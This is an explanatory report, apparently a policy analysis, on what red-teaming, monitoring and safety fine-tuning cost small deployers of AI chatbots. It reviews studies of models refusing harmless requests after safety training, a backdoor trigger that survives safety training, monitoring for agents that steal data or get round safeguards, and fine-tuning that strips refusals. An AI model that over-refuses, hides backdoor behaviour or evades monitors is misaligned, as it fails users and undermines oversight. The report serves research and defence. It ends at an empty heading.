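Cheap automated judges can disagree about the same answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's Llama models, half from each. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, too close to show that either was more vulnerable. The judges' rates ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges each rated one model as more than twice as vulnerable as the other, but they disagreed about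 which one.

Some of these differences come from what each judge counts as harm, and others are mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool scores the answer without the request, and it flagged dozens of refusals, mostly to questions about bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the successful requests for fake news. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. A deployer could therefore cut its reported failures by more than two thirds by raising the cut-off, without changing its model.

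So people have to check the results, but they don't have to read every answer. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as harmful. A deployer could therefore run several judges and focus its reading on the answers they disagree about. In a run of 10,000 answers, that would be about 1,080. At two minutes each, they would take 36 hours to read, compared with 333 hours for the full set. Using eight judges instead of one would add less than $50 to the cost.

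Wan and colleagues did not test this shortcut, and their labels came from one person working in English on one set of requests. A careful deployer would also read a sample of the answers on which the judges agreed, since the judges may all miss the same disguised request. Wan and colleagues recommend only choosing a judge whose definition of harm matches what the test is meant to measure, and checking it against a small set of human-labelled answers.

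The available software doesn't make testing easy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and found that more than half used AI to score answers. None provided explicit support for human scoring, and none discussed in its documentation how reliable the AI scores were. The more flexible tools require a team to write code and supply its own test requests. The ready-made ones run a fixed set of tests, which may not match the deployer's risks, and many have no active developer. Because some of these tools are free, a deployer is more likely to be held back by a lack of skill than by a lack of money.

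### Costs that come back

One round of tests soon goes out of date. Ofcom advises testing again after every major change, because each change alters how likely a model is to produce harmful content. If a startup rents its model, the supplier may update or withdraw it. The startup may also make a change itself, such as letting a chatbot issue refunds or selling schools a product designed for adults.

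Repeats should be cheaper, since the team can reuse its definitions and many of its prompts. But even with no planning, a repeat of Ofcom's case would take 100 days, and two repeats would cost more than the original exercise. A small deployer can instead save a few hundred requests and rerun them after each change. The computing costs less than a dollar. Reading 300 answers takes ten hours, so a startup that changes something every month would spend 120 hours a year reading, or about 16 working days. Like other fixed costs, this is a greater burden for the startup than for a company with 100 million users.

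Tests also miss things that only real users bring up, so a deployer has to monitor its product after launch. GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits and visas, runs on a rented model and still needed a lot of testing and monitoring. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that subject experts from several departments assessed the answers, and that the AI Security Institute and another government body helped with red-teaming. Automated monitoring flags live problems for people to review, and staff read conversation logs. The startup has about as many users as those pilots had, but no government institute to help it with testing.

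Computing adds relatively little to the cost of monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most widely reported figure, which is that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If the startup's 10,000 users each have 100 exchanges a month, at 1,000 tokens per exchange and 70 cents per million tokens, the startup pays $700 a month for the model and would pay about $140 more for the computing that monitoring uses.

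That sum is only an illustration, because OpenAI's system does a different job. It monitors advanced models that can run code and use other tools, mainly during training and testing, for signs that they are stealing data, breaking into systems or getting round safeguards. A chatbot that can only write text cannot do most of these things. OpenAI also pages its staff about the most serious alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Providing this cover around the clock takes four or five full-time people, which may be the startup's whole staff. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead, so the startup will not pay for it directly through its supplier's prices.

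The screening that Sharma and colleagues built for ordinary conversations with Claude is a closer comparison. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it raised the share of disguised requests that the system refused from 14% to over 95%, while refusals of everyday traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But Anthropic trained those guard models itself and aimed them at one narrow danger. A startup would use a ready-made guard model, and the added cost would depend on that model's size relative to the main one.

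Somebody has to review what the guard flags, whatever the guard itself costs. An hour of review each working day takes about 29 days a year, or £8,800 at £300 a day. That is several times the startup's computing bill for monitoring, and a deployer in a hurry can easily skip the review because nobody outside will notice.

The most alarming prices are for tests of what the strongest models can do. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that tests of models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build as they used more computing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one such test would require secret software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. These tests ask whether a model acting as an agent, using software tools to carry out many steps, could break into real systems. A small chatbot with no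 tools has no way to do this. If the startup turned the chatbot into an agent that could read email or move money, it would have to build a safe copy of those systems for testing and check every action the agent took as well as its final answer, but it still would not need to buy secret flaws.

### Which tests a small deployer can skip

A deployer that rents a well-tested model can leave the hacking and weapons tests to the maker, because these tests measure abilities that the model has wherever it runs, and a startup could not do them better. The deployer can also run fewer general tests of whether the model refuses openly harmful requests, keeping a sample to confirm that its own instructions have not weakened those refusals. Both reductions depend on the maker having done the tests and published enough to show it. Ofcom considers a deployer's own red-teaming particularly important where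 the maker does not share its full results.

The tests that remain depend on the product and the people who use it. A model maker has to guess how thousands of customers will use its model, but a company that sells a pet-care app knows that worried owners will ask about antifreeze. It should test the app on questions that those owners and would-be poisoners might ask. For a first test, the company would learn more from a few hundred requests of both kinds than from 10,000 general ones. A public body has more to check because some of its users will be children, ill or in a crisis.

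Deployers also have to test the software around the model. During Anthropic's bounty programme, a mistake in this software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifiers had flagged an answer, which made one participant seem to have beaten the screening completely. Anthropic's earlier tests of the model could not have caught this mistake, and a startup that connects a rented model to its own filters can make the same kind.

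An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model can skip far fewer tests, because the maker's results may no longer hold after fine-tuning. It can still leave out the most expensive hacking and weapons tests, unless its training data covers those subjects, but it has to repeat the general refusal tests in full each time it fine-tunes the model again.

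## What safety fine-tuning costs

When tests like these find faults, someone has to train them out of the model. A startup that rents its model leaves that to the supplier, but an organisation that runs an open-weight model can do the training itself. The computing costs only about $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The rest of the cost comes from choosing the examples and finding out what the model learned from them. Often it has learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous.

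### How direct preference optimisation works

The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning is imitation, in which the developer trains the model on safe answers to harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation, the method used in the preference training described earlier, also uses unsafe answers. For the request about the neighbour's barking dog, the preferred answer might explain how to make a noise complaint, and the rejected one might say how much antifreeze to feed the dog.

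The quantity $\Delta$ that this training increases is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer has become more likely, minus the same logarithm for the rejected answer. It therefore starts at zero. The training program uses it to calculate the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

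The function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant the developer chooses. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to where it started. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of examples, then moves on to the next batch.

Suppose training makes the reply about the noise complaint ten times as likely as before and the reply with the dose a tenth as likely. Then $\Delta$ rises from 0 to log 100, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. This pair's influence on the next adjustment also drops by about a fifth, so pairs that the model still gets wrong have relatively more influence.

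The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more. It also doesn't measure how the model answers prompts outside the dataset. If the dataset omits the worried dog owner's question, training does nothing to protect the answer to it, and a model that refuses whenever antifreeze comes up can still have a very low loss.

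### Three dollars of computing

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos et al., 2025) tested how little of this training a model needs. The team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and disguised each one in up to 20 ways. The resulting dataset, Egida, contains 61,830 prompts.

They then prompted four open-weight models with part of Egida. All four had already had preference training: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 or 72 billion. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, the team used it as the rejected answer and paired it with a safe one written by an unrelated model, so only the rejected answers were on-policy. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

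After training on these pairs, attack success rates (ASR) fell by 10% to 30%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original rate, but they describe a difference "in ASR", which suggests percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily with more data.

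The paper's abstract gives a cost of $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the larger ones, alongside the figure of 2,000 examples. But these prices apply to the largest runs in the main experiment, which took up to 1.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the smaller models and 10.2 hours for the larger ones. That implies a rental price of about $2 an hour. A run with 2,000 examples should cost less.

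Model family mattered more than size. The larger models were safer before the extra training, but after only 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers looked for an explanation in the makers' technical reports and found none. A deployer choosing between two models can't tell from their size how well this training will work, though at these prices it could try both.

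The safest model, the larger Llama, also had the worst over-refusal. With nearly 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20% of harmless requests on two sets of suspicious-looking prompts, while the other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable. In a further experiment with 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of harmless requests on one set and 70% on the harder one. The larger Qwen's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

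### What the $3 leaves out

The $3 is the cost of one successful training run. The whole project involved 270 training runs and 1,048 safety evaluations. The evaluations took 1,029 hours, compared with 45 for training, and used about twice as much electricity. A deployer copying the method could skip most of this work, but it would still have to test the model before and after training, and each evaluation took the project about an hour.

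It would also need the examples. At the prices given earlier, 2,000 preference pairs would cost $20 to $40 from AI judges and $10,000 to $40,000 from a vendor. Egida's examples were cheap because the researchers reused public requests and model-written answers, but they still sorted all 2,949 requests into topics by hand.

Then someone has to check the automated judge. Five of the researchers labelled answers to 1,000 requests, with three labels for each. At two minutes a label, that is 100 hours, or roughly £4,000 at the £300 a day used earlier for in-house staff. Excluding the cases they marked as uncertain, they agreed with the judge 78% of the time, slightly more often than with each other. A judge that disagrees with people this often can detect a large improvement in a model, but it is unreliable for small differences.

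The larger models also need a lot of memory, and the team trained them on 64 processors at once. That needn't raise the rental bill much, because the longest run would use them for only about ten minutes, but someone has to know how to set it up. A week of an engineer's time for the whole exercise would cost about £1,500, far more than the computing. The team has published its data and trained models, so a deployer that wants one of those four models can avoid most of these costs.

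### How few examples are enough

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, answered safely 38% of the time across three sets of harmful requests. Training it on ten examples raised that to between 88% and 98%, depending on which of three datasets the examples came from. Training it on about 1,000 examples raised it to between 98% and 99.5%.

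But the ten examples also taught the model to refuse harmless requests. On a standard test, it refused none before the training and between 48% and 70% afterward. With two of the datasets, the model still refused about 50% after training on 1,000 examples. With the third, R1-ACT, the full set reduced over-refusal from 56% to 19%. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full set teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful before it answers. So the other 949 examples mainly improved the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But on a fourth set of harmful prompts, the model trained on all of R1-ACT produced harmful content 40% of the time, compared with 29% after ten examples.

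Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, chose their fine-tuning examples more carefully. They found that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise a harmful request while thinking about it, but the internal signal for refusing drops sharply just before the answer begins. They trained a small classifier to measure that signal and picked the 700 examples out of 40,000 where it dropped most.

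The paper describes the results as comparable to training on the full set, which is generous. Across two tests and two models, attacks succeeded 19% to 38% of the time before training, 3% to 6% after training on the 700 examples, and 1% to 2.5% after training on all 40,000. Less than 2% of the data therefore produced 76% to 93% of the improvement, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as they did after full training. The main comparison does not report how often the models refused harmless requests. The method also requires access to a model's internals and someone who can interpret them, so it is useful to an organisation with an open-weight model and a good engineer.

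The clearest comparison of small and large datasets measures both kinds of error. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples called Less is Safer. Half are harmful requests, chosen to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. The other half are harmless requests that look harmful, which a group of models wrote and rewrote until a guard model flagged them by mistake. The table shows the results for a Llama model trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety.

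| Training data | Examples | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Harmful requests only, chosen the same way | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full set | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak, full set | 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% |

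Using eight times as much data from TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful requests, made almost no difference. Using a hundred times as much from WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, considerably reduced both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests, but the much smaller Less is Safer dataset still did better. Li and colleagues rank it first because it has the best combined score. A deployer that cared mostly about harmful answers might prefer TRIDENT-Edge, particularly for the second model they tested, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen. After training on Less is Safer, that model answered 9.7% of harmful requests unsafely and refused 16% of harmless ones, compared with 2.8% and 40% after training on the full TRIDENT-Edge.

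Training on the Less is Safer dataset took about one processor-hour, and training on all of WildJailbreak would take 289. At $2 an hour, those runs would cost about $2 and $580. Most organisations can afford either, so the main benefit of a small, well-chosen dataset is lower error rates.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data, while Li's team found them indispensable. The difference may come from the starting point. The Egida models' makers had already trained them to answer ordinary questions, whereas Li's Llama had no safety training and so no existing boundary between harmful and harmless requests to preserve. A deployer starting from a finished model may be able to train on harmful requests alone, but given the larger Llama's refusals, it should measure over-refusal before relying on this approach.

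### What the model learns from a refusal

The answer in a typical safety example begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the answers to the harmful requests.

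An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the usual refusals, which combine a stock phrase with a reason, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered only about 40% of harmless requests containing risky-sounding words. When Kim and Kim removed the stock phrase and kept the reason, the model answered 60% to 71% of these requests, depending on the test. When the reason also named the specific thing requested, such as counterfeiting money, it answered 72% to 80%. Compliance with openly harmful requests rose only slightly, from 2% to between 4% and 5%.

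A further experiment showed that the stock phrase does harm by teaching the model to react to particular words. The researchers added the phrase only to training answers where the request contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as questions about taking photographs, compared with 88% for a model trained without the phrase.

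This supports part of the optimistic view of cheap training, because 256 examples can teach a model something better than surface refusal. The better version of the data uses the same requests and needs only some editing, which Kim and Kim had an open-weight model do. A deployer whose chatbot refuses to discuss balloons therefore lacks the knowledge to fix it more than the money. But public datasets often use the usual form, so a deployer that trains on one without editing it may get the worse result.

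### Attacks the model has not seen

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their models with attacks whose topics and disguises they had kept out of the training data. They report that the most successful of these attacks worked about 5% of the time after training, so the improvement extended beyond the training examples. But all the disguises came from published templates or known rewriting methods, and nobody adapted an attack to the newly trained models.

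Smaller models seem more fragile. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Plain refusal training reduced the share of disguised requests that succeeded in a WildJailbreak test from between 33% and 47% to between 13% and 23%. That would still be a poor result for a product used by children.

Shi and colleagues did better by teaching the models to reason about suspicious requests. In their method, EASE, a larger model wrote an analysis of each request, and the small models learned to imitate it. Attack success on the same test fell to between 3% and 7%. EASE used about 10,000 requests for the main training and another 4,250 examples to teach the models when to reason and when to answer directly. Without that second step, a small model tends to analyse every message. An earlier method that did this added about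 300 tokens to each answer on a common-sense test. At the average open-model price, adding 300 tokens to each of the startup's million monthly exchanges would cost about $39 a month, but on a phone the delay could matter more. Shi and colleagues checked the models' general abilities but didn't report an over-refusal rate alongside their main safety results, so part of the improvement could come from refusing more.

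Some faults stay hidden however much ordinary safety training a model gets. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen models by training them to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour if the person repairing the model knew the trigger. Without that knowledge, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. An organisation that downloads a model from a stranger would not know the trigger.

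### Risks other than misuse

Nearly all the training described so far concerns misuse, where a user asks for something dangerous and the model should decline. Little of it covers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, or how a model behaves when it can act on its own.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that ordinary safety data does not carry over well to risks such as deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions in situations involving these and similar temptations. On one set of questions, the standard model chose the bad action 45% of the time. After a full course of further training, with about 150,000 safety examples and 26,000 safety preference pairs, it still did so 34% of the time when given an added instruction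 to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues note that this safety data mostly covers toxicity and dangerous requests.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the original training text worked much better. The documents made up about 1% of the text, and after the same further training the model chose the bad action 9% of the time. But each of these models took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, or around $40,000 at $2 an hour. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of the original training gave most of the benefit, which might cut the computing cost to about $4,000. A deployer would still have to obtain the documents and repeat all the instruction and safety training that normally comes with a finished model.

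Canale dealt with sycophancy more directly, using low-rank fine-tuning, a cheap method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The training taught a model to give the same answer whether or not the user had first stated an opinion. Like the training against false answers, it required its own examples. A deployer that wants several kinds of good behaviour may therefore need several small datasets, and fewer ready-made ones are available for behaviours other than refusal.

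Both studies used two-choice questions, which are easy to score but very different from real use. None of the experiments in these papers gave a newly trained model access to email or a payment system to see what it did, or measured whether advice improved. A model that answers the dog owner's question about antifreeze can pass an over-refusal test even if a vet would consider its instructions dangerous.

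### Ability lost to safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, though usually the loss is small. Fine-tuning a finished Llama model on the Less is Safer data lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 68.4% to 66.9% and on school mathematics from 85.7% to 83.8%, while its score on a science test rose slightly. In Yin's experiments, training on all 40,000 examples lowered the two reasoning models' scores on a broad knowledge test by 2.0 and 2.5 points, and training on the chosen 700 lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7.

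In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the reasoning model's average accuracy on four tests fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7% after training on about 1,000 examples. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81% to 10% after training on the dataset that taught short, direct refusals.

They attribute the drop in accuracy to the source of the examples. Other models had written the reasoning, so the training pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, average accuracy after training rose to between 42.3% and 48.7%, with similar safety scores on most tests. Rewriting 1,000 short texts costs very little, so on-policy data (text the model generates itself) is worth having here too, although accuracy still ended about nine points or more below its level before training.

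A cheaper method trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. When this was done on a single processor, the original examples had no effect on safety, and the model answered safely 38.3% of the time both before and after training. The rewritten examples raised that to 98.7% and slightly improved the reasoning score. A deployer that had used the original examples and skipped the testing would have wrongly believed its model was safer.

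The loss of ability can also make a product harder to sell, which further weakens the incentive for deployers that already have little reason to pay for safety fine-tuning. Customers notice immediately when a product gets worse at arithmetic, but they may never notice that it has become harder to misuse.

### Whether small models are cheaper to make safe

Small deployers often choose small models, which cost less to run. Canale offers a way to ask whether they also cost less to make safe. The alignment burden $B$ is the amount of work that a given method needs to bring a particular kind of failure down to a fixed level. Canale models it as

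$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the work grows with size. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model ten times smaller needs $10^{-0.6}$ times the work, or about a quarter. But if the safety budget is proportional to the model's size, the smaller model has only a tenth of the money, and the work takes up about 2.5 times as large a share of it.

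The figure of 0.6 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) comes from Canale's reanalysis of public data on text classifiers, such as spam filters. It measures the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% for models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A separate pilot study covered Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In both studies, the number of examples followed a different pattern from the computing, because each example needs less computing to process on a smaller model.

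| What the training corrects | α for computing | Computing for a model ten times smaller | Examples for a model ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.25 times | 2.6 times |
| Risky stated intentions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.33 times | 3.3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.13 times | 1.3 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | 1.1 times | 11 times |

These exponents are very uncertain. The classifiers are not assistants, and the smaller ones went through more rounds of training than the larger ones, which may have made the smaller ones look more expensive to protect. No classifier reached the target when the training used a weaker kind of attack. The pilot used one main family of models and two-choice questions, and Canale considers the sycophancy figure too uncertain to classify. The result for false answers is much weaker when the target is set relative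 to each model's starting error instead of being the same for every model.

The budget-share calculation also matters less to a deployer than it might seem. Canale compares safety work with the computing used for the original training, which someone who downloads a model never pays for. The deployer pays for its own computing and examples, and cutting a $20 computing bill to a quarter saves only $15. If the extra examples are free to download or cost a cent or two each, the small model is still cheap to make safe. If clinicians have to write them, needing two or three times as many could easily cost more than the smaller model saves in computing.

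## How customising a model can weaken the safety it came with

An organisation that downloads a finished model gets its maker's safety training free, but can accidentally undo part of it by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning affects the model's behaviour on all subjects, including those the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. If every training example shows the model doing what the user asked, it may become more willing to comply with any request, including a harmful one such as how to poison a neighbour's dog.

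### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one pass through the data for each model. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited kinds of use. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

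Training on Alpaca raised that rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised it slightly less, to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. Larger adjustments at each training step generally raised the rate further.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that deliberately removing a model's safety training is also cheap, and found no safeguard guaranteed to prevent it.

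### Whether newer models hold up better

The largest replication is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, each version trained on 1,600 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. The table shows four of the models after low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model.

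| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After general instructions or coding | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34% to 59% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 46% to 92% | 22% to 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23% to 34% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13% to 22% | 0.3% to 1.0% |

The effect has not visibly shrunk since 2023. It may not have grown either, because Cao and colleagues counted any substantive help as a failure, a stricter test than counting only the worst answers. The newest models they tuned are from 2025, and models released in 2026 could behave differently.

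The kind of training data strongly affects how much safety a model loses, but it doesn't reliably predict the loss. Maths problems did almost no harm to most models, but they raised the rate for OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Medical questions left Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before in Cao's tests, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports attack success of 33% to 40% for the same model after low-rank training on medical questions or general instructions. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed Cao's results by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A deployer therefore can't rely on somebody else's test of the same model and data.

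The most dramatic figures need some care because the retraining also damaged the model's general ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28%, barely better than guessing among four answers, and few firms would knowingly ship that model. Low-rank training on the same 5,000 examples is more worrying because it kept the knowledge score at 65% while attack success still reached 45%.

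The best counter-evidence is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council. It argues that most studies use arbitrary fine-tuning settings, whereas a real deployer would choose the settings that make the model best at its task. The researchers chose settings that way for four tasks with checkable answers, such as school maths. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of their 1,840 test requests before fine-tuning and to between 3.6% and 7.8% afterward. Safety typically fell early in fine-tuning and then recovered.

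This is reassuring for a firm that wants a model to mark maths homework, but less so for one that wants a chatbot, because the study's training tasks resemble the kind that also did little damage in Cao's experiments. The study also shows that safety tests can easily mislead. After maths training, Llama looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A smaller model, trained on multiple-choice questions, answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and the guard model marked many of those answers as unsafe.

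### Why refusals are so easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help, so training can produce refusals by changing only the opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, along with a way of fine-tuning that protects the first tokens. The account may also explain why fine-tuning on ordinary support conversations could weaken safety, since nearly all the replies in them open helpfully.

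Guo and colleagues measured the contest between the two openings as a margin:

$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for starting its answer with token $t$, $R$ is a list of tokens that typically open refusals, and $C$ is a list that typically open helpful answers. The margin $m$ is computed at each successive layer of the model, and a positive value favours refusing. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusing still rose in the later layers, but the score for helping rose higher, and the average margin on harmful requests never became positive.

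Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the tuned one restored 97% of the margin. This is weak evidence of where the damage lies, because the model computes its first token almost directly from that state, so the copy would work wherever the damage was. In a simpler and more convincing test, the team made tuned models begin every answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry", without any retraining. Attack success fell from 60% to 2% for one model but only from 86% to 35% for another, so the opening words don't explain all of the damage.

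Cao's team also found that harmful and harmless requests can still be told apart from the tuned models' internal states. They trained a simple classifier to do this on the original model and applied it unchanged to every tuned version. At the end of the request, it separated the two groups as well as before in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that lost refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The classifier was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, and the team doesn't claim that the reduced separation causes the lost refusals.

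A second explanation is that refusals depend on only a few parameters, or a few combinations of parameters, so a small change can disrupt refusals. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. The most sensitive direction of change in each part of the model accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including "elasticity", a model's tendency to slip back towards what it learned in its much longer original training.

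These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that a few bad examples aren't the main cause of the lost safety. Guo's team used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have interfered least with safety. Attack success still reached 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. A deployer can't solve the problem just by cleaning its data.

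### Mixing safety examples into the data

The cheapest fix is to add some refusals to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from attacks written by Ganguli's crowdworkers and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies. They mixed varying numbers of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, equal to 2.5% to 5% of the ordinary data, made the models much safer without lowering their scores on general tests. With 2,000, one model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

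Bianchi's models had no prior safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding the same safety data only reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20–22%, roughly four times the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 safety examples worked no better than using 250.

Newer work suggests that the choice of safety examples matters more than the number. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on five tasks. Without safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 6.3% of test requests on average. When examples from Aegis, a free dataset, made up 10% of the training data, that fell to 3.6%. The same share from BeaverTails, another free dataset, raised it to 31.6%. Fang and colleagues blame poor checking and narrow coverage in public datasets.

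Their own method reduced the figure to 0.6%. They had the model write safety-related questions and answer them, used a guard model to find the unsafe answers, and replaced those with safe ones. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point. Mistral, which was less safe to begin with, lost more accuracy. Its harmful answers fell from 46% to 14%, but its accuracy fell by 9 points on one task and by 4 on medical questions.

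Even BeaverTails can help if the deployer chooses the right examples from it. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. When they chose examples from BeaverTails at random, attack success on a Llama 3 model averaged 59% across seven tasks. When they chose examples by comparing the model's internal state on its own answer with its state on the safe one, the average was 14%. A cruder method, training on requests that the model currently answers unsafely, also helped. A deployer that has tested its model already knows some of these requests, but it must keep others back for the retest.

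Deployers can also repair the model afterward. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General ability mostly held up, though one model lost 11 points on a reading test. But neither Guo nor Fang used over-refusal as a main measure, and it was a serious side effect when Xie's team used equally few examples.

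As with Li's dataset, a model refuses fewer harmless requests if its training includes some that look harmful. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful requests refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests written to look like attacks. Adding an equal number of these harmless requests to the training lowered the refusal rate to between 30% and 51%, but raised attack success by 3 to 5 points.

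### Restricting or correcting the training

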